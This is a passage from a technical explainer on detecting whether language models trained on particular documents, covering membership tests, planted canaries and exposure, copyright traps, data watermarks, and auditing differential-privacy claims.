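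Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) respond to Zhang and colleagues in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. They accept that proving membership for a single text is intractable and instead select a set of texts with a known expected share of errors. They compute conformal p-values and multiply them by the estimated share of non-members among the candidates, which makes the test less strict when many candidates are members. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. On WikiMIA with Pythia 1.4B and a target of 5%, the measured error rate was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

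This confirms the statistics but doesn't test how well the controls are matched to the candidates, because WikiMIA's non-members all describe events from 2023 or later. The controls and the innocent candidates therefore came from the same period, as exchangeability requires. An owner who tested older documents against newer controls could not rely on this match. The lists also missed most of the members. At a target of 10%, the plain procedure found at most 1.7% of them in one of the models, and the adjusted version found at most 5.9%, even though the difference in dates makes WikiMIA's members unusually easy to detect.

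Banaei and colleagues avoided the matching problem by choosing at random which documents to train on. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to insert into the last training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own model from the same stage, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced text. The developer's model is close to the retrained model that Zhang and colleagues ask for. Each document's score was its average log-probability per token under the new model minus that under the developer's model.

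For documents that the model saw once, the test found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target identified no members, even when half the candidates were members. If only 0.2% of the candidates had been members, more than 99% of the documents flagged at a 1% false-positive rate would have been false positives. The test did much better on repeated documents. It found 79% of papers that the researchers had inserted eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

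Using one threshold for every kind of document was part of the difficulty. Research papers made up most of the inserted text, and even papers that the model never saw gained more than other non-members. This raised the threshold so high that few Wikipedia pages or StackExchange posts could reach it. With a separate threshold for each kind, the share of members found rose to 16.5% overall and 52.0% for StackExchange posts. A company that tests both memos and emails should likewise compare memos with control memos and emails with control emails.

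### A permutation test for a whole collection

The company may only need to show that a supplier trained on its documents, without proving which ones. In that case, it can combine the evidence in a *permutation test*, which measures how often a random relabelling of the documents would produce a difference as large as the real one.

Suppose the company flips a coin for each of six pairs of documents to decide which document to send to the supplier and which to withhold. It later subtracts the withheld document's score from the shared document's score in each pair and gets 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, for a total of 16. If the supplier trained on none of these documents, the opposite coin flip for a pair would only have reversed the sign of that pair's difference. The six coins can land in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. Only two of these, the actual result and the one where all six differences are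 positive, give a total of 16 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03.

With n pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, so a 5% test needs at least five pairs. For large collections, the tester can try a random sample of sign changes and add 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, as in the conformal test. If the documents aren't in pairs, the tester shuffles the labels "shared" and "withheld" among all of them. If a coin flip didn't decide which document in each pair was shared, the test depends on the assumption that either was equally likely to be.

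In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. Using a closely related paired test, they calculate that 13 pairs are enough for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. The number rises to 14 if the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and to 87 if it is the public checkpoint from before the last training stage. Scores that used no comparison model were barely better than guessing, so a tester who has only the model being tested would need far more pairs.

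A larger collection doesn't fix poor matching. In the same experiment, the model's average log-probability per token rose by 0.0421 on research papers it had never seen, probably because it had trained on many other papers. Training once on a particular paper added only another 0.0232. A tester who compared the inserted papers with Wikipedia pages would have mistaken the model's familiarity with research papers for membership, and adding more papers would have made that wrong conclusion look more certain.

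## Planting canaries and computing exposure

A tester who can act before training starts can put a random string, called a canary, in the training data and later compare it with the strings that could have been drawn instead. Because the canary was chosen at random, the strings left out are as well matched as controls can be, and the tester doesn't have to search for others.

### The procedure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the standard procedure. Suppose a developer is about to train a model on the freight company's emails and wants to know whether it would memorise an account number. The developer would take these steps:

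1. Define a format and a space of possible strings. The words "The account number for the Antwerp depot is", followed by nine digits, allow 10⁹ strings.
2. Draw one of them with a random number generator that gives each the same chance.
3. Record the string under seal, along with the format, the number of insertions, the score and the threshold. This prevents anyone from naming a different string once the scores are in. The developer can leave the record with a notary or publish its hash. A computer can quickly hash all 10⁹ account numbers and find the match, so the hashed record should also include a long random password.
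4. Insert the string into the training data a chosen number of times.
5. Train the model in the same way as the model intended for release, because the training settings affect how much it memorises.
6. Compute the probability that the model gives to the canary and to the strings that were not drawn, and find the canary's rank.

### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues summarise the rank in a single number:

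exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

For nine digits, the first term is log₂ 10⁹, or about 29.9. If the model gives the canary a higher probability than any other string, the rank is 1 and the exposure is 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000, the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure | Rank ÷ number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | 0.000000001 |
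| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.001 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 bits | 1 |

The last column follows from rearranging the formula:

2^(−exposure) = rank / number of possible strings

A canary's rank divided by the number of candidates is a p-value. If the model never trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of ranking 1,000th or better among 10⁹ candidates is one in a million. Exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of this p-value, so each extra bit halves the p-value. A 5% test requires an exposure of at least about 4.3 bits, and a 1% test requires about 6.6.

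Small exposures are therefore weak evidence of memorisation. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculates that if a model has memorised nothing, the median exposure is 1 bit, the mean is about 1.44 bits, and a quarter of canaries reach 2 bits by chance. If a developer plants 64 canaries and finds 16 of them above 2 bits, chance alone would explain the result.

Jagielski also relates exposure to statistical power. If the tester sets the threshold at the median canary's score, the test detects half of the canaries, and its false-positive rate is 2^(−median exposure). A median exposure of 10 bits gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The detection and false-positive rates are both estimated from samples, so the tester should report their margins of error.

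A canary with high exposure may still not appear in the model's output. Carlini and colleagues inserted "The random number is 281265017" into the training data of a small model. The canary ranked first among all 10⁹ possible strings, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But after "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have produced the wrong first digit. The developer should therefore measure extraction separately from exposure.

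### When the space is too large to rank

Scoring 10⁹ strings takes a lot of compute, and longer canaries make a full ranking impossible. The tester can instead score a random sample of the strings that were not drawn and compute the p-value in the same way as for control documents. With 9,999 sampled strings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,000, so the measured exposure is at most 13.3 bits.

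That p-value is valid at any sample size, but the sample may give a poor estimate of the canary's exposure in the full space. If 1 in 1,000 of all strings outscore the canary, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 of them, give or take 3, so the estimate is uncertain by about half a bit. The uncertainty is much greater when the canary outscores the whole sample. If it outscores a million sampled strings, its true exposure is at least 18.3 bits with 95% confidence, and could be as high as 29.9 bits.

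*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared each planted code with 19,999 others from the 2⁴³ possible codes. A code that ranked first among these 20,000 could still have ranked below hundreds of millions of the possible codes.

Carlini and colleagues avoid the limit by fitting a skew-normal distribution (a bell curve that can lean to one side) to the log-probabilities of a sample of strings, then calculating how much of its area lies beyond the canary's score. In one experiment, they had scored all 10⁹ strings, and the curve matched the scores closely. A statistical test on a million of the scores found no significant misfit.

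As with LiRA, however, the fit is hardest to check in the tail, where a memorised canary lies. Suppose the canary's score is 6 standard deviations above the mean of a fitted normal curve, giving an exposure of 29.9 bits. If the fitted standard deviation is 10% too small, the score is actually 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the exposure is 24.8 bits. The p-value from the fit is then about 34 times too small.

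The fitted exposure also has no upper limit. For a nine-digit canary, it can exceed 29.9 bits, which is the exact exposure of a canary that ranks first. This helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that does so by a wide margin, but the excess is not extra evidence of training. A tester making an accusation should rely on the p-value from the sample and use the fitted exposure only to describe how strongly the model memorised the string.

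### Why the false-positive rate is at most k/N

The limit that Zhang and colleagues prove for a randomly shared document also holds for a canary. Here N is the number of possible strings, and the tester claims a leak if the canary ranks in the top k. A string's rank is the number of strings, including itself, that score at least as high as it does, so ties worsen the canary's rank.

Take any model that was trained without the canary. It gives each of the N strings a fixed score, and at most k of them can rank in the top k. The canary is a uniform random draw that had no influence on the model, so the probability that it is one of those k strings is at most k/N. Another training run might have produced a different model with other strings at the top, but the limit would have been the same. The average over all possible models therefore can't exceed it either:

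false-positive rate = average over models of Pr(canary in the top k | model) ≤ k/N

For nine digits and k = 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million. The tester doesn't need retrained models or knowledge of the developer's training data or methods. This is why Zhang and colleagues accept canaries as proof of training.

The proof requires a uniform random choice. If an employee makes up the account number and picks 123456789, almost any model will rank it near the top, because that sequence is common on the web. Dates and telephone numbers cause similar problems.

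The canary must also be independent of the rest of the training data. If an employee finds the string in an email and asks about it on a public forum, a model could learn it from the forum without training on any of the company's emails. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend random-looking text that only a web crawler is likely to encounter. A string that many people copy, such as the one the BIG-bench benchmark publishes to mark its files, doesn't meet this condition. A company that sends documents to three suppliers should draw a separate canary for each, or it won't know which copy the developer used.

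Finally, as with documents, a company that plants 100 canaries must either name the one it will test before seeing the results or correct for testing all 100.

### The first experiments

Carlini and colleagues ran their experiments before large language models existed. They trained their main test model, which had about 600,000 weights, on 5 megabytes of financial news to which they had added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120". Given "My social security number is 078-", the model completed the number correctly with greedy decoding. In another run, a nine-digit canary reached the maximum exposure after a single insertion.

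Inserting a canary once had more effect then than it would in a modern training run, because the model went through its training data many times, whereas developers now usually train on each text about once. In a test on a tenth of the financial news, exposure was 3 bits after the first pass and 8 after the third. These results are therefore compatible with the *Hubble* finding that texts that appear once are almost undetectable.

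To check that exposure measures a real risk, the researchers wrote a search program that extends the most probable partial strings first. It found a fully memorised nine-digit canary in about 10⁵ steps instead of 10⁹. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the fitted exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. Both values are close to the 29.9 bits at which a canary should rank first. The researchers also trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent real credit card or social security numbers. The search recovered three of the ten numbers they tested.

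*The Secret Sharer* then tested Smart Compose, which Google had trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest the rest of a sentence. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words, with one or three of the words as the secret, and the researchers inserted them between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised exposure to only about 10 bits. Exposure measures rank, so 10 bits puts the canary in the top thousandth of possible phrases. It does not show that the model is 1,000 times more likely to generate the canary than another random phrase, which is how *The Secret Sharer* interprets it. With a three-word secret and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, at least a billion phrases would rank above the canary.

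*Differential privacy* prevented memorisation, while the common ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely did not. This kind of training limits how much any one example can change the model by capping its influence on the weights and adding random noise. In the small model, fitted exposure fell from 31 bits to between 1.1 and 3.2, although the model also became worse at predicting text. A parameter called ε measures the strength of the privacy guarantee, with smaller values meaning more privacy. Exposure fell even when ε was so large that the guarantee was meaningless in theory.

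Canaries can also show that a privacy guarantee is false. Under the simplest form of differential privacy, the power of any membership test is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. Jagielski derives from this that

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

If the developer inserted each canary once and measured a median exposure of 10 bits, ε must be at least 6.2, ignoring sampling error. A claim of ε = 2 would then be wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the code. If each canary appeared several times, the tester has to divide this lower bound by the number of copies.

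### Canaries that a data owner can plant

A data owner can plant canaries without the developer's help by putting them in documents before anyone collects them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of hiding a random string in a news article, in a part of the web page's code that browsers don't display but a crawler may copy.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model would memorise such strings. The name comes from the fictitious streets that mapmakers used to add to catch anyone copying their maps. The researchers generated passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens with a language model and inserted each into a different book, between 1 and 1,000 times. The books then became part of the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. The researchers used three methods to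 tell the traps from similar passages they had held back, and the table shows the AUC for the method that performed best overall.

| Repetitions | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Most of these values are close to guessing. Even at the best value, a planted trap scores higher than an unplanted one only about three times in four, which is far too weak to accuse anyone based on a single trap. A publisher with thousands of articles could combine many traps, but a novelist can hardly repeat a 100-token passage 1,000 times in one book, unless the copies are hidden in code that readers don't see. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in a web page this way and confirmed that the crawler software used for Common Crawl picked it up.

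In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) propose adding the same random string to many documents. The owner later compares the model's average loss on that string with its loss on random strings that were never used, in a rank test like the one above. The paper's second watermark replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which changes the tokens the model receives but not what a reader sees. Unlike random strings, lookalike watermarks weaken one another if several owners use them.

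To find how many copies of a random string make it detectable in a large model, one study looked for strings already in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model. It used hashes, which look random, can be up to 128 characters long, and are common on web pages about programming. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times were reliably detectable at a 5% false-positive rate. One 128-character hash with only 12 occurrences scored 10 standard deviations from the average for random strings, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Repetition within one document helped detection less than repetition across documents.

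BLOOM's size probably explains why it needed so many fewer copies than CroissantLLM. Dilution can't explain the difference, since the traps repeated 1,000 times made up at least as large a share of CroissantLLM's training data as the hashes that occurred 90 times did of BLOOM's. The owner of a few hundred documents could therefore detect that a large model was trained on them, but might miss it in a small one.

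Detecting traps or random strings requires log-probabilities, which many services hide. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) developed a watermark that can be detected from the model's generated text alone. The owner lists words that are common in the documents and randomly draws 250 pairs as a secret key. The owner then uses a language model to edit the documents so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. To test a suspect model, the owner has it generate thousands of texts and measures which pairs appear together unusually often.

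If the model never trained on the edited documents, the pairs in the key should be no more unusual than any others. If 2% of all possible pairs exceed the threshold, about 5 of the 250 pairs in the key should exceed it by chance. If 15 do, the p-value is about 0.0002. As with a canary, the false-positive rate depends only on the random draw of the key, so it holds for any model.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the method detected training in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 and 10 for two earlier methods that also use only the model's output. But the tests covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When the watermarked text made up 0.7% of that dataset, the method still worked on the two larger models but not on the two smaller ones. A language model acting as judge also found that the editing had changed the meaning of 4% to 7% of the texts,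 which would be unacceptable in a contract.

### How deduplication and filtering remove canaries

Repetition makes a canary easier to detect but also easier to remove. Developers often deduplicate their training data, because repeated text wastes computation and can make the model worse. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes two common methods. One deletes any repeated stretch of at least 50 tokens, which would eliminate the extra copies of a 100-token canary. The other compares short fingerprints of whole documents and removes near-duplicates, so it would keep the copies if the documents around them were different.

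An owner can evade the first method by varying the copies. Shilov and colleagues planted ten copies of a 100-token trap and replaced four tokens in each, one in every block of 25. This leaves at most 48 tokens between neighbouring replacements, so no unchanged stretch reaches 50. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the traps, which makes memorisation easier than in the original training. With four tokens replaced at random positions, the AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten identical copies and 0.59 for a single copy. Placing one replacement in each block instead made little difference to detection. The AUC was still 0.68 with 32 tokens replaced.

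Other filters look for text that doesn't resemble ordinary writing. Meeus and colleagues report that their traps passed the usual filters of this kind, but a program that masks personal data may remove a nine-digit account number. A developer can also convert lookalike letters back to normal ones. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested several kinds of watermark against deduplication and filtering. The random strings and the repeated passages each failed at least one of these steps.

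Their own watermark passed every step. It consisted of 25 differently worded texts about the same invented fact, such as a dish called the Heritage Pie. The longest shared phrase, "The Heritage Pie is a", appeared in only five of them. But readers may believe an invented fact and repeat it elsewhere, which would break the independence that the rank test needs. The owner would also have to draw the fact at random from a list of equally plausible ones, or there would be nothing to rank it against.

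### Why a missing canary does not clear the model

If a planted canary ranks no higher than chance, the developer may still have trained on the documents that contained it. A filter may have deleted the canary and kept the surrounding text. Only the developer can check this, by searching the processed training data for the canary.

A canary that stays in the data may also have no detectable effect on the model. A large training set dilutes it, and Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble* that a model can forget texts it saw only early in training. A canary that would be easy to detect in a small company's model can therefore be undetectable in a commercial one.

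Canaries inserted the same number of times can still have very different exposures, depending on when they appear in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions and planted 64 four-digit codes, each eight times. The maximum possible exposure was 13.3 bits. When the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, stayed constant, the median exposure was 3.7 bits for codes in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for codes in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does in practice, the median was 8.8 bits for the early codes and only 1.3 for the late ones, hardly more than chance.

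A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the data. Codes planted four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the run also included codes planted more often. Carlini and colleagues suggest planting canaries at many frequencies in one run, which saves computation but may exaggerate how well the model memorises rare secrets. These effects change the test's power but not its false-positive rate, because a randomly drawn code that the model never saw still has a random rank.

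A developer who reports a negative result should give the number of canaries, how often and when they appeared, and how many passed the threshold. If 40 canaries appeared ten times each and none passed, the chance that such a canary passes is below about 7% with 95% confidence, assuming the canaries behave independently. The developer can conclude that the model rarely memorises strings like these after ten appearances, but a real password that appears in 100 emails could still leak.

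## Choosing canaries that resemble real secrets

A canary test measures how much a model leaks canaries, but the developer wants to know whether it leaks real records. Suppose a developer plants 40 random account numbers in the freight company's emails, trains a model on the emails and finds that none of the numbers leaked. The emails also contain salaries, customers' names and the plan to close the Rotterdam depot. The result is weak evidence about whether the model leaks this information, unless the model memorises it about as easily as random digits.

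The choice of canary affects the power of the test, and therefore how strongly a negative result suggests that the model does not leak. It also affects how far a positive result applies to real records, since a model that memorises a bizarre string may have memorised nothing from an ordinary email.

### Digits, sentences and rare tokens

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, repeatedly trained models on random strings of 1,024 letters, using alphabets of 2 to 26 letters. At first, most of the models learned only which letters occurred and guessed among them, getting half the letters right with a two-letter alphabet but only about 4% with 26 letters. Later they learned which letter came at each position, and they memorised the strings that used 26 letters sooner than those that used two. Pythia 1B and Phi-2.7B had still not memorised the two-letter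 strings after 100 passes.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Memories*, seem to have found the opposite. The models they tested came closer to reproducing training texts that compress well, which are usually repetitive. But they measured only how close the output was to the original, without subtracting what a model could have guessed. The two results are compatible if predictable text is easier to reproduce but its memorisation is harder to detect. A model gets much of such text right without memorising it, so memorising it changes the score less.

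The common kinds of canary therefore give different errors when a developer applies the results to other records:

| Canary | Real records like it | Likely error for other records |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits or letters | Account numbers, passwords | Overstates how detectable ordinary emails are, and may understate how easily a model reproduces them |
| Natural-looking sentences | Memos, minutes, emails | Understates how detectable passwords and other unusual strings are |
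| Very rare or invented tokens | Almost none | Usually overstates how detectable real records are |

### Canaries designed to be memorised

A developer who wants to know the worst case can choose canaries that the model will memorise easily. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) added a single secret token to each sample of ordinary text. They compared choosing the token at random, as earlier testers had done, with several other methods, including picking the rarest tokens in the training data, picking pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, and adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary that appeared nowhere else. They then fine-tuned ten models, which saw each canary about once. The table shows the share of canaries they detected in three of the models at a 1% false-positive rate.

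| Model | Random token | Rarest token | Unlikely pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

With Qwen, a developer who used only random tokens would have missed most of the leakage that a better canary could detect. Panda and colleagues argue that developers' own reports, such as Google's for PaLM 2, may understate leakage for this reason. But the improvement depends heavily on the model, and for Llama the new tokens did worse than random ones, so no single canary design reliably shows the worst-case leakage.

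Detection also depends on the kind of training. These models learned to predict only the secret token. When the researchers trained Qwen to predict every token, as developers do in pretraining, detection fell to 13.2% for new tokens and 0.8% (no better than chance) for random ones.

New tokens also don't look like anything a customer would write. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) tried to make canaries that are both realistic and easy to memorise. They asked Google's Gemma 3 to write internal emails for an American energy company around 2000, and raised its temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At 0.8 the emails read normally, but at 3 they look almost like random tokens.

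For each temperature, they generated 6,000 canaries, planted a random half among Enron's emails and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the combined text. They ran two tests on the first 60 tokens of each canary. The detection test measured how much fine-tuning had raised the canary's log-probability. The reconstruction test gave the model the first 50 tokens and checked whether it completed the next 10, allowing up to five edits. They then subtracted the number of successful completions for the unplanted half from the number for the planted half.

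High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect, but those with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 were the easiest to reconstruct. Both kinds leaked more than real Enron emails that the researchers had held back and planted as canaries, so a developer who tested with either kind would probably overstate the risk to a typical email.

Strings of 60 random tokens worked poorly as canaries unless the researchers planted each one 30 times. The likely reason is that they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. In a smaller Gemma model, the best temperature rose as they added trainable weights, and when they trained all the weights, they detected random tokens almost perfectly. A developer should therefore choose canaries to suit the training method as well as the data.

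These results come from one collection of emails, and the researchers planted far more canaries than a developer would want in a real product. At ten copies each, the canaries replaced 6.4% of the training data.

### Whether the model could copy the secret during training

Fine-tuning data often consists of an input and the answer the model should learn to give. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that memorisation depends heavily on whether the secret is already in the input. In one task, the input was a rough email and the answer was a polished version ending with a four-digit code. If the rough email also contained the code, the model could learn to copy it. It then failed to recall the code when the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions in training. If the code was blacked out in the rough email, the model had to memorise it to get the answer right, and a few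 repetitions could be enough.

Suppose the freight company fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats. If customers state their account numbers and the agent repeats them, the model can predict the repeated numbers by copying them from earlier in the chat, so training does little to make it memorise them. If the agent instead looks the numbers up in a database that the model never sees, the model has nothing to copy, and training pushes it to memorise them. Canaries that imitate the first kind of chat would badly understate the risk of the model leaking numbers from the second.

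The test prompt should leave the code out as well, or the model could simply copy it.

### Leakage through synthetic text

A company may keep its fine-tuned model private and publish only text that the model generates, for example so that others can train on realistic emails without seeing real ones. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such synthetic text still reveals what was in the training data. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews or news articles. Each of 1,000 canaries had a 50% chance of being included in the training data, and they planted each included canary 12 times.

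One tester had the model's probabilities, while the other had only the synthetic text and scored each canary by how common its word pairs were in that text. The table gives each tester's AUC.

| Data | Canary | With the model's probabilities | With synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary review | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews | Unusual generated text | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News | Ordinary article | 0.993 | 0.676 |
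| News | Unusual generated text | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Unusual canaries were the easiest to detect in the model but the hardest to detect in the synthetic text it generated. Even if the model has memorised a strange sentence, it rarely generates anything similar when asked for a film review. As the canaries became more unusual, detection from synthetic text fell to chance.

Meeus and colleagues built canaries with an ordinary beginning, which the model is likely to generate, and an unusual ending, which it is likely to memorise. With 16 copies of each canary, the best of these designs reached an AUC of 0.760 for film reviews, compared with 0.741 for ordinary canaries and 0.673 for entirely unusual ones. The improvement is modest, and for news one mixed design did worse than both the ordinary and the entirely unusual canaries.

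A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from synthetic text as from the model. Searching the synthetic text for the canaries would have revealed almost nothing, because on average the text contained 4.9 of the four-word sequences in a planted 50-word canary and 4.1 of those in an unplanted one. A company that checks its synthetic emails only for exact copies of real ones could miss this kind of leakage.

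Mitchell and colleagues found a much stronger test, in which they fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and scored the canaries under it. This model can pick up many small changes in wording at once, and they could use it to reconstruct the endings of some canaries. High-temperature canaries were again the easiest to detect, and random tokens were the hardest. With the older word-pair test, canaries with a real beginning and an unusual ending were easier to detect, so the best canary also depends on the test. Direct tests of the original model remained much stronger, so withholding it still gave substantial protection.

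### Guessing the coin flips

Testers can also use canaries to put a lower bound on ε, the parameter in a claim of differential privacy, without calculating exposure. In the simplest form of the guarantee, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0, the record has no effect. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and if ε is 4, it is about 55.

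Testers used to estimate ε by training hundreds of models with and without a canary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed that one model is enough if it contains many canaries:

1. Flip a separate coin for each canary, and include it in the training data only if the coin lands heads.
2. Train the model and score every canary.
3. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
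4. Count the correct guesses and find the largest ε that is too small to explain the count.

Before training, the odds that a given canary is included are 1 to 1. Under the guarantee, the trained model can be at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. Seeing the model can therefore shift the odds to e^ε to 1 at most, and a guess is correct with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

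This limit is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. The scores all come from one model, so they are correlated, but the coin flips are independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to be high than if each guess were independently correct with this probability. (The more general form of differential privacy allows a small probability of failure, δ, which this explanation ignores.)

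Suppose a developer claims ε = 0.5, and an auditor flips a coin for each of 1,000 canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor guesses "included" for the 50 canaries with the highest scores and "excluded" for the 50 with the lowest, and gets 80 of the 100 right. If the claim were true, each guess would have at most a 62% chance of being correct, and the chance of 80 or more correct guesses would be about 1 in 10,000, so the claim is almost certainly false. With 95% confidence, ε is at least 0.96, the value at which the chance of 80 or more correct guesses would be 5%.

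The auditor has to fix the number of guesses in advance. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) notes that the bound can be quite sensitive to this number and that earlier researchers tried several values and reported the highest result. Reporting the highest result can make the bound too high, just as testing many documents produces false claims. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) describes a version that fixes the number beforehand.

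A low bound doesn't confirm that training was private. Disproving a claim of ε = 4 takes at least 166 guesses, all correct, so 100 correct guesses out of 100 would not be enough. Weak canaries lower the bound further. Panda and colleagues audited GPT-2 models trained with ε = 4 and found an average bound of 0.97 using canaries with new tokens, but only 0.09 using canaries with random tokens. When the model saw each canary only about once, the bound was zero even with new tokens.

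Canaries can also interfere with one another. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detectability without Interference* that if two canaries are similar, training on one also changes the score of the other, which makes it harder to guess which was included. They got higher bounds on image models by choosing canaries that affect one another less.

Canaries used to audit a differential privacy guarantee don't have to resemble real records. The guarantee covers every possible record, so it is false if it fails even for a bizarre string. But a high ε measured with bizarre strings doesn't show that ordinary emails are at risk.

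### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Real secrets also differ from canaries in how often and when they appear. In the randomised *Hubble* experiment, Wei and colleagues compared models with 1 and 8 billion weights, trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens. Memorisation increased with the number of weights and decreased with the amount of data. A developer who tests canaries in a small trial run can therefore overestimate or underestimate memorisation in the final run, which usually has more weights and more data.

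Texts inserted only in the last quarter of training were easier to extract than the same texts spread over the whole run. If the freight company's emails are added to the training data late, canaries spread evenly over the run would make the risk look lower than it is.

The result also depends on which detail the tester asks for and what the tester already knows. Each inserted biography contained nine details about an invented person, such as a birthday, an email address and a random identifier. After 16 copies, the larger model trained on less data could identify missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt included most of the biography, but its accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Some details were easier to recover than others in the same biography, so a developer who fails to recover a customer's email address can't assume that the customer's job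 is unrecoverable too.

Canaries may also need to vary in wording. Wei and colleagues also trained on differently worded versions of each biography. At high repetition, the larger model answered questions that gave only the name more accurately when trained on these versions than when trained on exact copies. The Rotterdam closure probably appears in many emails in different words, so a canary sentence repeated word for word could understate how well a model learns the plan.

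In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found little interference between inserted texts when they compared inserting the full set with inserting only the books, only the personal data or only the test questions. This doesn't contradict Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that frequently repeated codes make rarer ones easier to detect, because the *Hubble* comparison removed other kinds of text but kept the frequently repeated texts of the same kind.

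### Memories that appear later

A text that the model can't reproduce now may reappear after further training. Duan and colleagues gave Pythia 1B 32 tokens of a training text and compared its next 64 tokens with the original. For some texts that they counted as seen only once, the output was more than 50 edits away from the original at one checkpoint and fewer than 10 away at a later one. They also recovered these texts from the earlier checkpoint by adding small random changes to the weights, trying 200 variations and keeping the best. This failed for texts that the model hadn't yet seen.

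This is good evidence that a single checkpoint can hide text the model is close to producing, but weaker evidence that the model memorised it from one exposure. The published examples include a Creative Commons licence notice and an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel. Many versions of such texts exist online, and the researchers excluded only matches of at least 30 tokens within the part of training they studied. They also chose these texts because a later checkpoint reproduced them, but did not choose the unseen texts that way. A predictable text could therefore have behaved the same way without being memorised.

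The hidden texts had a lower loss than other texts, so a tester can look for them by scoring probabilities instead of only reading outputs. The tester still needs equally predictable controls.

### What to vary

The developer should start by listing the real secrets in the data and noting what they look like, how often they appear, whether the wording changes and when the model trains on them. The canaries should cover that range, and some should be unusual enough to test the worst case.

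For the freight company's emails, the developer could use three kinds of canary: account numbers, invented depot closures and emails generated at high temperature. Assigning each canary at random to 0, 1, 10 or 100 copies gives 12 groups, and 1,200 canaries would put 100 in each. If none of the 100 canaries in a group were detected, the developer could be 95% confident that the group's detection rate is below about 3%. Half the closures could appear in varied wording and half as exact copies. The developer should place the canaries at random positions in training, with some near the end.

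The developer should repeat the run without the 100-copy canaries if its budget allows, since they may make the rarer ones easier to detect. It should also test each canary with little context and with a lot.

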